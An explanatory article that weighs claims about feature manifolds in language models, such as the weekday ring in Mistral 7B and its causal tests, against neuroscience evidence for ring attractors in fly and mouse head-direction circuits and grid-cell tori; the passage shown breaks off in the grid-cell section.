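# Testing claims of feature manifolds in language models against the standards of neural population geometry

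## What a feature manifold is and what is claimed about it

A feature manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface in the space of a neural network's internal states, along which researchers report that the values of one concept lie in order. In the best-known example, the weekday ring, a language model's internal states for the words "Monday" to "Sunday" lie in calendar order around a circle. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have reported many more. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists loops for months and numbers, curves for the years of history and for the characters in a line of text, and smooth surfaces for colour in image models.

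Neuroscientists report the same kind of structure in animal brains, where the "concept" may be the direction in which the head points. In both fields, "manifold" sometimes means only that some points look like a circle in a suitable plot. Sometimes it means that the network computes with the circle, or that the network's activity returns to the circle after being pushed off it. These claims need different evidence, and disagreements about particular cases are often about which claim an experiment supports.

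### Activity as a point in space

The neuroscience paper *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* describes the activity of N neurons as a point in N-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. For example, the numbers of spikes that three neurons fire in a short time window give a point in three-dimensional space. A recording over many windows gives a cloud of points, which usually fills only a small part of the space because the activity of neurons in a circuit tends to rise and fall together.

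The same description applies to a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is this list at one layer and one token position. In Mistral 7B, a small open model often used in work on the weekday ring, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. An interpretability researcher can read all of these numbers exactly and rerun the same sentence at will, whereas a neuroscientist gets noisy measurements from some hundreds or thousands of neurons out of many more.

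The activation at the word "Monday" depends on the sentence around it. To get one point per day, called a centroid, researchers average the activations over many prompts that share the day. Averaging makes the ring look tidier than it is. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the activations for any one weekday were widely dispersed in excerpts of ordinary web text.

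People can't visualize 4,096 dimensions, so the pictures also rely on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A plot of only the first two or three directions leaves out the rest of the variation, so a shape can look simpler than it is. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) added the third principal component to plots of the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and showed that the loops weave up and down along it.

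Because a manifold can bend through more dimensions than it has itself, researchers measure its dimension in two ways. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is one for any curve. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions the surrounding space must have for the manifold to bend as it does. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. One number, from 1 to 150, fixes the position on the curve they found, but six principal components were needed to capture 95% of the variance among the 150 centroids, one for each count.

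Modell and colleagues suggest that a network may use six dimensions to represent one number because this lets the next layer compute more from it. Much of what a layer does is linear readout, which means taking weighted sums of the activation's entries. If the values of a quantity z lie along a simple arc, a weighted sum can recover z and little else. If the curve also bends through directions that track z², z³ and so on, weighted sums can produce any polynomial in z up to the highest of those powers. Gurnee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a separate dimension for each of 150 counts would be wasteful, but a single straight line would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

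### From directions to curves

Before circular features were found, most interpretability work assumed that each concept is a direction in activation space. The older form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that this direction is fixed, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the few concepts present. The activation for an input x is then Σ ρ_f(x)·v_f, where v_f is the direction of feature f and ρ_f(x) is a non-negative number for how strongly f is present. A sparse autoencoder applies this hypothesis by training a second network to learn a large dictionary of directions and express each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them.

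The hypothesis combines two claims, which Chris Olah separated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thought the second mattered far more, and a circular feature is compatible with it. Each point on the circle is then the tip of a ray from the origin. In a circle of days of the week, moving out along Tuesday's ray means "more strongly Tuesday", and moving around the circle means a different day. Modell and colleagues formalize this by letting the direction v_f(x) vary with the input within a small subspace (a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions), so that ρ represents the strength and the direction represents the value.

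So a ring is consistent with linearity in Olah's sense. It is still unclear whether the ring is a single unit or several ordinary directions that happen to look circular when plotted together.

### How Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that are either independent, so that p(a,b) = p(a)p(b), or never active together. Their example of independence is a two-dimensional plot of place names, which splits into latitude and longitude. Dog breeds, with one direction per breed and only one breed present at a time, illustrate the other case. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because, at every rotation, the horizontal coordinate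 narrows the vertical one down to two values, and no straight line runs along more than a small part of the circle.

Real data never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates (the amount that one reveals about the other) over all rotations. A high value counts against independence. The mixture index is the largest share of points that any thin straight band can catch. A low value counts against the feature being a mixture of parts that are not active at the same time. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon also have a fairly low mixture index, because no line passes through more than two corners. If the clusters are equal in size, a band catches about two sevenths of the points. A feature can therefore count as irreducible whether or not any points lie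 between Monday and Tuesday, and Engels and colleagues state that their definition does not require continuity.

To search for such features without deciding in advance what to look for, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. Training penalises an autoencoder for every dictionary direction it uses at once. Two directions are enough to span a circle, but most points on the circle would need both, so the autoencoder tends to learn many directions spaced around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting point clouds. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually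 appeared in the second and third principal components, since the first tracked intensity, and the full object looks more like a cone than a ring.

The model might not use a ring that appears in a plot, so the next step was to test it on a task where the ring could be useful. The prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covered every combination of starting point and duration, 49 for weekdays and 144 for months.

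| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. GPT-2 therefore has the ring but cannot do the sums, which is a reason not to infer a computation from a shape. Llama and Mistral failed at the same arithmetic when it was written in bare notation, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

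Steering means changing a model's activations during a run in order to change its output. An interchange intervention is a stricter form in which the new value comes from a run on another prompt. For example, researchers might replace the part of the activation thought to represent the day with the same part from a sentence about Friday. Engels and colleagues used a related method. They took the activation at the starting day's token, reduced it to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from those components to a unit circle on which day α sits at (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). To change Monday to Friday, they set the point on the circle to the position this formula gives for Friday. They set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts, in case the day was also encoded there, and let the run continue.

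They did this for each of the 49 weekday prompts with the six other days and each of the 144 month prompts with the eleven other months, which came to nearly 1,900 interventions per model and layer. They measured the difference in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, between the original answer and the correct answer for the new starting day or month. In the early layers of both models, intervening on the two-dimensional circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from the other prompt. In Mistral, the effect declined around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final token.

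Writing to the circle also usually beat swapping the top five principal components, but this is limited evidence because the swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, possibly with the original day still in it, while the circle method erased the rest. The plane that the sparse autoencoder found without knowledge of the task provides better evidence. At layer 8 of Mistral, writing to that plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the specially fitted circle (more negative is stronger). At layer 6, the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect (0.029), while the autoencoder's plane still reached −2.32.

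Engels and colleagues also inserted points from across the disc and beyond it into layer 5 of Mistral, using 21 radii and 100 angles. They concluded from the model's top answers that the angle encodes the starting day.

As far as the authors knew, this was the first demonstration of circular representations of concepts with a causal role in a language model. It is best treated as a starting point. The authors noted that their definition of a feature is purely statistical, and that they could not explain why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. Later experiments have changed how the ring should be interpreted, but it helps to distinguish its possible meanings first.

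### Five claims

The claims below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to establish, but a later claim does not always require the earlier ones. For example, an arrangement can affect the output without being continuous. All of the claims depend on a weaker one, that the activation contains the information at all, meaning that a simple classifier can predict the day from it.

The claim about shape is that the points for a concept's values lie near a curve or surface whose layout matches the concept. The classifier could still work if this were false. For example, the seven weekday centroids might be equally far from one another, with Thursday no closer to Friday than to Sunday. Seven points can be arranged this way in six dimensions, and all 360 closed tours through them would then have the same length. Gupta and colleagues checked the tours for the rings they fitted in Llama 3.1 8B,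 Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and the shortest was always the calendar order. A random arrangement would pass that check about once in 360 tries. The smooth curve in the pictures is weaker evidence, because such curves are usually drawn with a spline, which can pass through any seven points in any order. Shapes other than circles are also possible. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) scored competing shapes for concepts of time and found circles for some and lines or clusters for others.

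The continuity claim is that the points between the centroids are also meaningful. Olah suggested testing whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would favour a continuous feature. Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and assume that values and directions in activation space match one to one and continuously. Under this assumption, if the values form a circle, the representation must be a loop, and if there are m separate values, it must be m separate points. A ring of weekdays is therefore a loop only if the model represents something like time through the week. Otherwise it is seven separate points on a circle.

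If the claim about shape were true but the claim about continuity were false, the centroids would still be in calendar order, but no natural sentence would produce an activation halfway along the arc between two days. If an experimenter forced the model into such a state, its behaviour would switch suddenly from that of one day to that of the next. Gupta and colleagues report a pattern close to this, in contrast to a time-of-day result that Engels and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of continuity.

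A manifold has a **causal effect** if moving an activation along it changes the output in the way the position predicts. Without this effect, an observer could still read the day of the week perfectly from a ring of activations, but swapping Monday for Friday on the ring would not change the model's answer. Engels and colleagues mention an actual example, a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers 0 to 100 in GPT-2 that, according to earlier work, plays no causal role.

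Successfully swapping one day's centroid for another's shows that the location matters, but it does not test how the days are arranged, because the swap would work just as well if all seven were equidistant. To test the arrangement, researchers have to compare routes between days. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day to another, both straight across the ring and around the fitted curve. Along the curve, the outputs shifted through the days in order, while on the straight route probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. They concluded that the geometry is "not merely incidental".

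*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a successful swap establishes that altering a representation is sufficient to alter behaviour, but not that the representation is necessary, because the same behaviour might come about by other means. Engels and colleagues averaged away everything outside the circle, so their result shows that the circle can carry the starting day, but not how much the unmodified model relies on it.

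**Use in a computation.** The claim is that the model gets its answer by operating on the geometry. For "two days from Monday", the obvious operation is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, from Monday's angle to Wednesday's. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do something like this. But a model could also treat the position on the ring as a label and look up the answer in a table of 49 entries. Writing Friday onto the ring would redirect the answer correctly in both cases, so every intervention in the experiment above would come out the same if the geometry had a causal effect but the model did not compute with it. A test of this claim has to examine the intermediate steps, to check whether the model forms the quantities a rotation needs and whether changing them has the effects a rotation implies.

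Engels and colleagues called the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, which is a stronger claim than their interventions support. Goodfire made the strongest general version of the claim in its essay, writing that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks".

The **attractor dynamics** claim is about how activity changes over time. The review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* explains that in a continuous attractor, connections among the neurons create a continuous family of steady states instead of a few isolated ones. Activity can stay at any of these states, and it returns to the family if it is pushed away. In a ring attractor, the family forms a closed loop. If only this claim were false, activity pushed off the manifold would stay off or wander, and the manifold might disappear once the input that had been moving activity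 along it stopped. It is not obvious what the claim would mean for a transformer, because a run passes through each layer once per token and gives the activity no time to settle.

### Why the comparison with neuroscience

Several interpretability researchers have compared features in language models to populations of neurons in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues liken the features that track character counts to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, because in both cases each unit responds to one range of a continuous quantity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) starts from the same idea, that a population of units can represent a quantity that no single unit fully encodes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) includes a table of corresponding methods from the two fields, which pairs sparse coding with sparse autoencoders and the decoding of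 brain activity with classifier probes.

Interpretability research shares methods with neuroscience, so it risks repeating mistakes that neuroscientists have already made. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. Visual category can be decoded across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. In zebra finches, silencing a song region abruptly stops the song, while permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The results differ because sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so an experimenter who saw only the silencing result would overestimate the region's role. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) from a language model, later components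 partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues use such cases to distinguish information that a network represents from information it uses, and showing that a part matters from showing what it does. The same distinctions apply to a manifold's shape, its causal effect and its use in a computation.

Neuroscientists have also become stricter about the word "manifold". In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) call a low-dimensional structure a "subspace" if it has only been found with a linear method such as PCA. They reserve "manifold" for a geometry that reappears across sessions, animals or splits of the data, has curvature or topology that a flat projection misses, and has been shown to constrain what the population does. By that standard, many published feature manifolds would count as subspaces for now.

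Neuroscientists also distinguish two sources of a manifold. A population may inherit the manifold from the variable it encodes, so any population that tracks a circular quantity ends up with a ring. Or the circuit's own dynamics may impose the manifold, whatever the input. A plot of the ring looks the same in either case. In an attractor network both sources are present, and the ring should persist when sensory input stops, which neuroscientists can check in a sleeping animal.

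## Ring attractors and the evidence for one in the fly brain

Let x be the activity of all the neurons in a circuit at one moment, and let dx/dt = F(x) describe how it changes without outside input. A continuous attractor is a connected set of states, at least one-dimensional, on which F(x) = 0 and to which activity returns after a small push. In a ring attractor, this set is a closed loop. The circuit can store a direction because activity can rest at any point on the loop. Noise changes the stored direction only when it pushes activity along the loop, since activity returns to the loop from nearby states.

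Theorists proposed ring attractors in the 1990s to explain head-direction cells, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular direction. These cells keep signalling direction in the dark, so some circuit has to store the direction and update it as the animal turns.

### How connections hold a bump of activity

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analyse a version of the model that is simple enough to solve with algebra. It has N neurons, with preferred directions θ_j at even steps of 2π/N around the circle. Neuron j receives a total input h_j and fires at a rate φ(h_j), which equals h_j when h_j is positive and zero otherwise. The input obeys

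τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k)] φ(h_k) + c

The term −h_j is a leak, which on its own would make the input fade with a time constant τ of 0.1 seconds. Every neuron receives the same constant drive c. The signal v represents the animal's turning speed and is zero when the animal is still. J_I is negative and J_E is positive.

Suppose v is zero and the neurons that prefer directions near east are firing. The cosine term raises the input to neurons within 90° of the active ones and lowers the input to the rest. The J_I term lowers every neuron's input by the same amount. Neurons whose total input falls below zero go silent, which leaves a single bump of active neurons. The cosine terms add up to J_E·R·cos(θ_j − ψ), where ψ is the average direction of the firing and R grows with its strength. The input from the network therefore peaks where the bump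 already is, which keeps it there. The bump can't spread around the whole ring because more firing in one place increases inhibition everywhere. Noorman and colleagues call the J_E term local excitation and the J_I term broad inhibition, although the cosine term is also inhibitory beyond 90°.

The eigenvalues of the equation near a steady state determine what happens after a small push. A push along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes in size over time as e^(λt), so it dies away if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive and persists if λ is zero.

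Moving the bump slightly around the ring means raising the neurons on one flank and lowering those on the other, in the pattern sin(θ_j − ψ). The leak removes this pattern and the recurrent connections put some of it back. For a bump centred symmetrically on its active neurons, the balance is

λ = (1/τ) [(J_E/N) Σ sin²(θ_k − ψ) − 1]

where the sum runs over the active neurons. For example, take six neurons, four of them active, at 30° and 90° on either side of the centre. The squared sines are ¼, ¼, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.5. If J_E is 2.4, the connections put back 2.4 × 2.5/6 = 1 times what the leak removes. So λ is zero, and the bump stays at its new angle.

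In a ring attractor, a push off the ring must decay, so every eigenvalue except the one along the ring must have a negative real part. Some patterns of change across the active neurons cancel out in the weighted sums, so the connections provide no input to counter the decay. For these patterns, λ = −1/τ, and the push shrinks to 37% of its size within a tenth of a second.

When the animal turns, the v term adds v·R·sin(θ_j − ψ) to the inputs. This raises the input just ahead of the bump and lowers it just behind, so the bump moves. In a large network, the bump's speed is v/(τJ_E), and it stops when v returns to zero. The bump's position is a running total of the animal's turns, so the network can track heading without landmarks.

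### Head-direction cells in waking and sleeping mice

A single head-direction cell is weak evidence for a ring attractor, because a neuron tuned only by vision and the sense of balance, without input from its neighbours, would fire in the same way. But in a ring attractor, the connections fix the angles between the cells' preferred directions, so those directions should shift only together. Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues (2024), in *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, rotated a visual landmark around mice while recording from the postsubiculum, a cortical area rich in head-direction cells. Across six sessions and 411 head-direction cells, the preferred directions turned with the landmark and with one another. The tuning of inhibitory neurons turned with them, although many of these neurons respond to several directions. But the mice could see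 the landmark, so it might have shifted each cell's preferred direction separately.

Head-direction cells whose preferred directions lie less than about 60° apart tend to fire together in a waking mouse, and they still do during sleep, when the mouse can't see landmarks. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, looked for the ring in recordings from the thalamus and postsubiculum, without using measurements of where the mice were facing. After nonlinear dimensionality reduction, the activity formed a ring both while the mice foraged and during REM sleep.

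Persistent cohomology, a method that counts the holes in a cloud of points across all distance scales, also finds one loop that persists over a wide range of scales in the thalamic activity in both states. Distance along a closed curve through the waking points is enough to recover the mouse's heading, apart from an arbitrary starting point and direction of rotation. Equal turns of the head therefore cover equal lengths of the curve. A circuit that adds up turning speed needs this property, because otherwise the same turn would count for more at some headings than at others.

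So current sensory input can't be the only thing that keeps these cells on a ring. The recordings also contain some evidence of attraction, because during REM sleep, activity off the ring tended to move back towards it, while movements in the two directions along the ring roughly cancelled out. Noise probably accounts for part of the return. Spike counts in a short window fluctuate, so a nearer point will usually follow an unusually distant one even if nothing pulls the activity back. A stricter test is to push activity off the manifold, which neuroscientists have done with a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus.

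During REM sleep, the angle wandered like a random walk. It wandered 20 to 50 times faster than a matched attractor model predicts from independent noise in each neuron. Most of that noise would push activity off the ring, and the displacement would decay. The fast wandering therefore suggests an input that pushes activity along the ring, as v does in the equation.

In non-REM sleep, persistent cohomology detects no lasting loop. The overall firing rate rises and falls in this stage, so the points spread over a cone whose tip is near zero firing. The angle around the cone still corresponds to heading, and the same attractor model reproduces the cone if its overall drive fluctuates. A test for a loop can therefore miss a ring attractor that is still there.

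These recordings don't show where the attractor is, because the thalamic cells might copy a ring that another region maintains. Noorman and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had been able to measure the pattern of connections among mammalian head-direction cells.

### The fly's compass

In the fruit fly, the ring is visible under a microscope. Its compass neurons, or E-PG neurons, have dendrites in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. Each neuron occupies one wedge, and neighbouring wedges represent neighbouring directions. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, gave these neurons a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. They fixed the fly's head in place and let it walk on a floating ball, whose rotation moved a stripe around the fly on a curved screen. A single bump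 of activity travelled around the ellipsoid body as the stripe moved.

Seelig and Jayaraman tested whether the ellipsoid body maps the visual scene by showing the flies a scene with several features. Such a map should have produced a wider and more complicated pattern, but they again saw one bump, about 85° wide compared with 82° for the single stripe. Two identical stripes on opposite sides also produced one bump. The angle between the bump and the landmark varied from fly to fly, as it might with a compass whose zero point is arbitrary.

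When the stripe suddenly jumped, the bump moved to match it, but sometimes slowly. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* reviews experiments in which vision and self-motion disagree, and reports that the bump may follow partly, jump or become unstable. A circuit that simply passed on a weighted mixture of its inputs would not behave like this.

In complete darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns, although errors built up over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes kept its position for more than 30 seconds, about a hundred times longer than the fading of the fluorescent signal could explain. Even after the signal became faint, a bump reappeared in the expected wedges when the fly started walking again.

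Neither vision nor movement could have held the bump in place during these pauses. But each cell might have stored its own activity, since some neurons can keep firing without support from others, or the compass neurons might have been copying a memory held in another circuit.

### Replacing the bump with light

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested these possibilities by making the compass neurons signal a false direction. They added a light-sensitive channel to the cells and aimed a laser at one part of the ellipsoid body while the fly flew on a tether. A new bump formed there and the old one faded. Once the laser was off, the new bump settled at a natural size, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly.

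If the compass neurons had only been copying another circuit, the old bump should have come back when the laser was turned off. If each cell had stored its own activity, stimulating one group of cells should not have erased the activity of another. Kim and colleagues concluded that the compass neurons are part of the attractor, and that neither cell-intrinsic mechanisms alone nor slowly decaying visual input could explain why the bump persisted.

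The old bump might still have faded because strong activity in one place shut off sensory input to the others. To test this, Kim and colleagues stimulated two places at once, with constant laser power at one and increasing power at the other. Above a certain power, the second bump always suppressed the first, as expected if the neurons inhibit each other through recurrent connections.

In darkness, the bump drifted gradually around the ring, which suggests that neighbouring neurons excite one another. A winner-take-all circuit, in which neurons compete but don't excite their neighbours, would also leave only one bump, but that bump should sometimes vanish and reappear somewhere distant.

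Kim and colleagues also estimated how far this excitation reaches. With cosine weights like those in the equation above, a bump should need a stronger stimulus to jump farther, whereas with narrower excitation, distance should make no difference. The laser power needed for a 180° jump did not differ significantly from that needed for a 90° jump, and the strength of the input was closer to the narrow model's prediction. The fly's connections are therefore probably narrower than a cosine. Noorman and colleagues' algebra relies on cosine weights, but their simulations with a different weight profile behaved similarly.

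This experiment gave evidence about persistence but not about integration, because the bump seldom followed the fly's turns during tethered flight in darkness. Kim and colleagues suggest that the tether deprives the fly of normal signals from its halteres, small organs that sense rotation.

### From turning the bump to turning the fly

Evidence for integration comes from walking flies. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans et al., 2017) and *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (Green et al., 2017) describe neurons that correspond to the v term. These shift neurons receive the heading signal from the compass neurons and send it back to the ellipsoid body displaced to one side. Some displace it clockwise and others anticlockwise, and their activity depends on how fast the fly is turning, so a turn strengthens the input to one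 side of the bump. Green and colleagues found that the compass does not track heading properly in the dark without these neurons, and that stimulating them shifts the bump in a predictable direction.

Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, tested whether the fly's compass affects its behaviour by stimulating PEN1 neurons, one type of shift neuron. They gave these cells a receptor for ATP and released a small puff of ATP onto them while the fly walked. The bump jumped, as it would if the fly had turned. The fly then typically turned in the direction that would bring the bump back by the shortest path, and in 40% of trials the bump returned to its original position. In control flies that lacked the genetic driver for the receptor, the bump rarely jumped after the puff.

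Clockwise jumps led mostly to right turns and anticlockwise jumps to left turns. The puff could have made the fly turn just by startling it, but that would not explain why the direction of the turn depended on the direction of the jump. A steering neuron two synapses downstream of the compass also often fired just before the compensating turn. The comparison of turning directions used a small sample of 53 trials from four flies. Rayshubskiy and colleagues analysed only trials in which the bump had been steady beforehand, because they assumed the fly was then trying to hold a course.

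The laser experiment overwrites the stored value directly, like an interchange intervention in a language model. The PEN1 experiment instead changes the value through the pathway that normally updates it, so it provides better evidence about how the circuit computes. It also shows that the position of the bump matters.

### What the wiring diagram adds

Many circuits could produce a moving bump, so neuroscientists also wanted to see the connections. According to the modelling paper *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021), the attractor model requires excitation among neighbouring neurons to sustain the bump, global inhibition to stop it spreading, and sideways connections to move it when the fly turns.

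Researchers have used electron microscopy to trace these connections in the fly. According to Noorman and colleagues, the anatomy and the recorded activity together have the key features of a ring attractor, including the loop from compass neurons to shift neurons and back that theorists proposed in 1995. This makes it much less likely that the bump comes from an unrelated mechanism that only resembles a ring attractor. However, a map of synapses doesn't give the effective strength of J_E, and further experiments are needed to establish how the properties of individual cells contribute to persistence.

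The wiring also raised a problem for the theory, because the fly has only about 8 or 16 computational units (sets of neurons with the same preferred direction). In the idealised model with infinitely many neurons, the zero eigenvalue follows from symmetry, since rotating a steady bump by any angle gives another steady bump. With eight neurons, symmetry guarantees this only for rotations in steps of 45°.

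### A continuous ring or a few preferred angles

Theorists therefore expected the bump in a small ring to settle at one of a few separate angles. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, found this in models of the fly and locust circuits. Three seconds after they removed the stimulus, the bump had usually moved to the nearest of these angles, although the angles were less sharply defined in the fly model.

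Noorman and colleagues looked for three signatures of a discrete ring in the fly. If the ring is discrete, the bump should drift to a preferred angle when the fly stops, stay stuck when the fly turns slowly, and move unevenly when the fly turns faster, speeding up and slowing down as it passes the preferred angles. Plotting the activity of a turning fly would not settle the question, because the turns could carry the bump through every angle whether or not the ring is discrete.

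They imaged the compass neurons of ten flies walking on a ball in darkness, for up to 100 minutes each. To measure drift, they compared the bump's position at the beginning and end of every pause longer than 300 milliseconds. Most drifts were close to zero, and the bump showed no apparent tendency to end up at particular angles. To measure integration, they fitted a straight line relating each fly's turning speed to the speed of its bump, separately for left and right turns. They then checked whether the remaining errors depended on the bump's position, looking in particular for patterns that repeated 8 or 16 times around the ring, to match the number of units. In several flies, the bump moved at a consistent speed at all angles and appeared to track slow turns well.

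The comparison used these flies to show how well the circuit can perform, but not all flies tracked their turns equally well. Seelig and Jayaraman had earlier reported that the bump did not follow very small or slow turns, which is one of the expected failures of a discrete ring. Walking on a ball with its head fixed may impair the fly's sense of its own movement, so it is hard to tell which errors come from the attractor. The fluorescent signal is also slow and noisy. The data can rule out strongly preferred angles, but they can't distinguish a ring with very weakly preferred angles from a ring with none.

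Noorman and colleagues then worked out how a small network could avoid the expected failures. The formula for λ above shows why they usually occur. Suppose the network again has six neurons, but J_E is now 3. When three neurons are active, the connections put back only three quarters of a push along the ring, so λ is −2.5 per second. When four are active, they put back one and a quarter times the push, so λ is +2.5 per second. The bump moves away from angles where four neurons are active and settles at one of six angles where three are active.

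In general, let J*_n be the value of J_E that makes λ zero when n neurons are active. Between two such values, the rates near the stable and unstable angles are

λ_s = (J_E/J*_n − 1)/τ and λ_u = (J_E/J*_(n+1) − 1)/τ

The bump gets past the preferred angles only if the turning speed exceeds about ½·Δθ_s·|λ_s|, where Δθ_s is the width of the region around each stable angle. For the six-neuron network, these formulas give:

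| J_E | Active neurons | Bump when the input stops | Slowest turn the bump can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | stays at any angle | no lower limit |
| 6 | 2 or 3 | drifts to one of 6 angles | about 75° per second |
| 4 | 3 | stays at any angle | no lower limit |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | drifts to one of 6 angles | about 38° per second |
| 2.4 | 4 | stays at any angle | no lower limit |

When the turning speed v is just above the limit v₀, the bump moves very unevenly. The ratio of its slowest to its fastest speed is approximately (v − v₀)/(v + v₀), so at twice the limit, its fastest speed is still about three times its slowest.

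At the special values of J_E, the number of active neurons stays constant as the bump moves, because one neuron goes silent at the trailing edge just as another becomes active at the leading edge. Between these changes, the active neurons form a linear system with one zero eigenvalue, so the bump can rest anywhere along a short line of states. The next group of active neurons has the same connections, rotated by one step, and therefore the same eigenvalues. The complete ring consists of N such line attractors joined end to end.

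The number of active neurons in a bump can range from 2 to N − 2, and each number has its own value of J_E, so a network of N neurons has N − 3 tunings that give a truly continuous ring. Four neurons are enough with this connectivity, and a fly-sized ring of eight units has five suitable tunings. Noorman and colleagues proved this for threshold-linear neurons with cosine weights. In simulations, they also found suitable tunings for a smoother response function and for 16 neurons arranged on a torus, a surface that theorists use to model grid cells. With the smoother function, both J_E and J_I had to be tuned.

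Small networks that perform this well are more sensitive to tuning than large ones. For a given standard of accuracy, the acceptable range around each special value of J_E grows at least in proportion to both N and the value itself. Larger networks also have more special values, so the total acceptable range grows at least as N². An error in J_E that would hardly affect a large ring can give a small ring clearly preferred angles.

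Even with perfect tuning, noise moves the bump. Noorman and colleagues added independent random noise to every neuron and ran 10,000 simulations of 20 seconds each with no turning input. The bump drifted like a random walk because, with a zero eigenvalue, nothing corrects errors along the ring. Resistance to this drift grew linearly with the number of neurons and was greater for narrow bumps, which correspond to large values of J_E.

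The real bump drifted less than these simulations predict. Noorman and colleagues suggest that properties of individual neurons may help hold it in place. This is compatible with the laser experiment, which showed that cell-intrinsic memory can't be the whole explanation but could still contribute. Noorman and colleagues also suggest that the fly might adjust its local excitation at contacts between compass neurons. Nobody knows whether the fly relies on such fine tuning, or how accurate its compass is when the fly moves freely.

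Large networks also need some tuning, because differences between real cells and synapses can create preferred angles. Theorists have proposed several ways a brain could correct for this. In one, neurons scale their synapses up or down to keep their activity within a set range. Noorman and colleagues think similar mechanisms might work in small rings, but these mechanisms would have to adjust the overall strength of excitation as well as its evenness around the ring.

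## The torus of grid cells and what tests of shape can show

Grid cells allow a sharper test of the attractor theory than head-direction cells do, because the shape of their manifold can't come from the variable they track alone. Grid cells track a rat's position, which in a box is a point in a flat square, but attractor models predict that the cells' activity stays on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

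### Why a module traces a torus

Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. The cells in one module share the spacing and orientation of this pattern, but each cell's pattern has its own offset, called its phase. If the spacing is 60 cm and the rat walks 60 cm along one axis of the grid, it reaches the same point in every cell's pattern. Every cell then fires as it did at the start, so the activity has gone around a closed loop. A 60 cm walk along a second axis, at 60° to the first, takes the activity around a different loop. The module therefore has one state for each point in a rhombus with 60 cm sides, and leaving the rhombus through one side is the same as entering through the opposite side. Joining both pairs of opposite sides makes a torus.

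This torus has an intrinsic dimension of two but bends through more dimensions. A hexagonal pattern is approximately the sum of three waves, and tracking the phase of each wave takes two dimensions (a sine and a cosine), or six in total.

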